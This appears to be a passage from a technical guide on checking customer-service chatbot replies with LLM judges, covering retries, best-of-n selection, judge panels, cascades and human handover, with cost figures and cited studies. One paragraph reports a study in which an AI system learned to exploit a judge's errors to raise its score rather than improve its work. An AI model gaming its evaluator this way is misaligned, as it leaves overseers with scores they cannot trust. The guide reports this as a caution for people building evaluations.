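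The table uses the earlier costs of $3 for an escalation and $60 for a bad reply, and leaves out the cost of writing and checking extra drafts.

| What the shop does with a flagged draft | Escalated | Bad replies released | Share of released replies that are bad | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates it immediately | 775 | 200 | 2.2% | $14,300 |
| Retries once, then escalates | 128 | 265 | 2.7% | $16,300 |
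| Retries twice, then escalates | 35 | 286 | 2.9% | $17,300 |
| Retries until a draft passes | 0 | 296 | 3.0% | $17,800 |

The last row follows from a short formula. If *b* is the chance that a draft for a given question is bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that the released reply is bad is

*b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

For a hard question, the share of good replies among the drafts that pass is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.475) = 0.30. Easy questions never produce a bad reply. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the equivalent limit for a system that picks at random among the drafts that pass. Writing more drafts cannot raise the share of good replies above that limit.

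Retrying until a draft passes leaves more bad replies than escalating because some questions are harder than others. If every question had the same 5% chance of a bad draft, both methods would leave 2.2% of replies bad.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the more attempts a model needed to pass an automatic check on a maths problem, the more often mathematicians rejected the passing solution. The model tried each problem up to eight times, and a program checked the final answers. Mathematicians then reviewed 100 passing solutions from each of three groups. They rejected 28% of those that passed within two attempts, 35% of those that first passed on the third or fourth, and 49% of those that took five to eight. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected only 12.6% of a larger sample from the last group, so a second automatic check might have missed most of the flawed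 solutions.

A single retry would cost the shop less than immediate escalation if feedback cut the share of bad drafts on hard questions from 50% to below about 26%. To keep bad replies at 2.2% of those released, feedback would have to cut that share to about 12%.

### When a judge selects among drafts

The retry example assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every bad draft. A real judge misses some kinds of error more than others, so retrying until a draft passes favours drafts with those errors. The same happens if the product generates several drafts and releases the one with the highest score. The more drafts the judge scores, the more likely it is that at least one contains an error it tends to miss.

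Several recent studies have found that choosing or revising responses to suit a model judge can favour ones the judge wrongly rates highly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges from different model families chose among 16 programs and could favour convincing but wrong ones. The extent of this depended partly on how strict the instructions were. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI system that repeatedly revised itself to raise a judge's score. It learned to exploit the judge's errors because that was easier than improving the work.

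The number of drafts also affects the error rate. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that with an imperfect judge, the error rate rises once the number of drafts passes an optimum. With a nearly ideal judge, more drafts kept helping. An earlier study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), found that extra attempts soon stop helping, and can make results worse, when accepting a wrong answer does harm.

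Selection can also work well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges to pick the best of several answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions, and to guide revisions. Both methods improved the answers, as rated by a separate model. That model may make some of the same errors as the judges, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

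How well selection works also depends on the task. Iyengar used a combined score from several judges and reward models to select among answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On a set of maths problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer chosen at random from those that judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for the random choice.

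The shop should measure its error rate on the replies customers receive, since a catch rate measured on first drafts may not apply to third drafts. People should label these replies, because the automated judge that selected them has already passed them.

### Second judges and panels

A second judge helps only where its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the shop's example, the first judge releases 200 bad replies. A second judge that also catches 60% would find 120 of them if its errors were independent. If it also missed four out of five of those replies, it would find only 40. It would also flag up to 450 more good replies.

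Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent judges really are. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 of the sentence pairs in MNLI, the entailment dataset described earlier. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

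*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to less than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets the panel was less accurate than its best member, at 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped.

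Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge. A company without labels might pick a worse judge, and a panel would give it some protection against that. The sample was also deliberately chosen to include many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations.

Iyengar's results show that a majority vote strengthens whatever most judges already conclude, so it removes errors that only a minority of them make. On the maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine randomly assigned verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of right answers that the system submitted hardly changed. On GPQA, the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised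 the share of right answers submitted by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

A much larger second judge can also be wrong. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a support assistant at a Romanian government agency that could not send its data to outside services. The agency ran a judge with 744 billion parameters on a single machine to review answers over a weekend, at about nine minutes per verdict. A human audit found about 76% of the first 21 verdicts sound. The audit had already cleared three of the five answers that the judge had marked as completely disagreeing with the real solution. The agency uses the judge's averages to decide where to look, and a person confirms any single verdict before staff act on it.

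### Passing uncertain cases to a second judge

A cascade costs less. A fast judge scores every reply and passes only the uncertain ones to a slower judge. Decision models seem well suited to the first stage because they are cheap and return a probability with each verdict. Rao tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three of the smaller general-purpose models.

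All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, drawn from nine sets of human-rated texts that included chemistry answers, medical conversations, essays and dialogue. Jev's verdicts cost about six cents in total and took 29 seconds. The three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev and took between 14 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes. They cost 32 to 357 times as much as the Decider and took about 6 to 42 times as long.

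Comparing each decision model with three language models on nine sets gives 27 comparisons.

| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate than the language model | 4 | 8 |
| Significantly less accurate | 4 | 5 |
| Within five points | 8 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 9 |
| Confident errors that the language models repeated | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Repeats expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
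| Largest gain from a cascade, in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Jev and the Decider could therefore replace these language models for many criteria at a small fraction of the cost. They were less useful alongside the language models, which gave the same wrong answer in most of the cases where Jev and the Decider were most confidently wrong. Rao checked each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven sets with ordered levels. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with people.

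A cascade keeps the first judge's confident verdicts and sends the other cases to a second judge, so it can beat the second judge only where the first is confidently right and the second is wrong. Jev had few such cases. The 2.7-point gain is a best case, because Rao chose the confidence threshold on the same data that measured the gain. In the main test, with a threshold chosen on separate data, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and on six of the nine sets the cascade did worse than the best single judge, by up to 7.3 points. The Decider had less room to improve because it was already the most accurate single judge on most of the sets.

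With larger models in the second stage, no cascade scored more than 1.7 points above the best single judge of either size. Rao did not test the vendors' flagship models, which might make different mistakes. Taking the middle verdict of a panel of judges was never significantly more accurate than using the panel's most accurate judge alone.

A cascade that matched the best language model's accuracy cost less than half as much as that model on seven of the nine sets when Jev ran first, and on six when the Decider did. These savings were less common when the language models read the whole rubric in one call, which makes those models cheaper to run.

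Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because on the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Rao gave every judge the criteria without worked examples, and examples might have changed which mistakes the judges shared.

### Handing the conversation to a person

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, combined a cheap check, a judge model and human agents in its support chatbot for delivery drivers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* that the cheap check compares each reply's wording with the company's help articles. If the wording matches closely, the reply passes. Otherwise, the judge model examines whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits the conversation and whether it follows company policy. DoorDash had tried using a more sophisticated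 check alone, but it was too slow and expensive. Since few replies failed, Jia and colleagues suggest passing the conversations where they did to human agents.

According to DoorDash, the system cut hallucinations by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%. But a response can use wording similar to its source without being supported by it, so the headphones draft could pass the first check before reaching the judge.

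DoorDash has since reported another 90% reduction, from a different change. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that made mistakes because its input contained too much raw data. The team replaced the data with a structured summary and tested dozens of versions in simulated conversations, using judges whose ratings they had compared with human labels. Hallucinations fell by 90% in the simulations, and the improvement carried over to live conversations. If the shop's check keeps flagging the same false promise, correcting the assistant's input may likewise help more than handling each failure separately.

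According to Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents*, the company's supervisor models can block a reply, rewrite it or nudge the agent, while ordinary code enforces the absolute rules. The company acknowledges that supervisors share some of the limitations they are meant to detect. It gives no figures for how well the supervisors work.

None of these companies reports how often its check stops a good answer. A chatbot that escalated every conversation would have no hallucinations, so DoorDash's 90% could have come with a few needless handovers or with thousands. DoorDash also does not explain how it counted hallucinations for its 2024 figure. If a judge did the counting, the total would leave out any errors the judge missed.

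False alarms do the most harm when nobody deals with the blocked answer. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI agent wrote one fix for each bug in a set of software bugs, and a judge blocked fixes it scored below 0.5. The share of bugs solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the judge rejected correct fixes and nothing replaced them. The shop would have the same problem if it replaced every flagged reply with an apology and no employee followed up.

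### Delay and streamed replies

Every retry adds another draft and another check to the customer's wait. Jia and colleagues call this delay a notable drawback of their system. Suppose the shop's assistant takes four seconds to write a draft and half a second to check it. Most customers wait 4.5 seconds. If the product retries until a draft passes, almost 8% wait at least nine seconds, and just over 1% wait at least 13.5 seconds. The average number of drafts is only 1.1, so the average waiting time would not show how long these customers wait.

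A product can retry unnoticed only if it hasn't shown the draft to the user. If it has already streamed a promise of a refund, for example, it has to retract the promise, and a customer who has acted on it may not see the correction.

The shop could instead check one sentence at a time and show each one once it passes. The customer would see text sooner, but the check would run several times per reply, each time without the sentences that come later. If the third sentence failed, the shop could delete or rewrite it, but the customer would already have read the first two, so any new draft would have to continue from them.

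A reply about opening hours can probably stream immediately, since a mistake would do little harm. For refunds, it is safer to hold the whole reply, show the customer that an answer is on its way, and allow at most one retry before an employee takes over.
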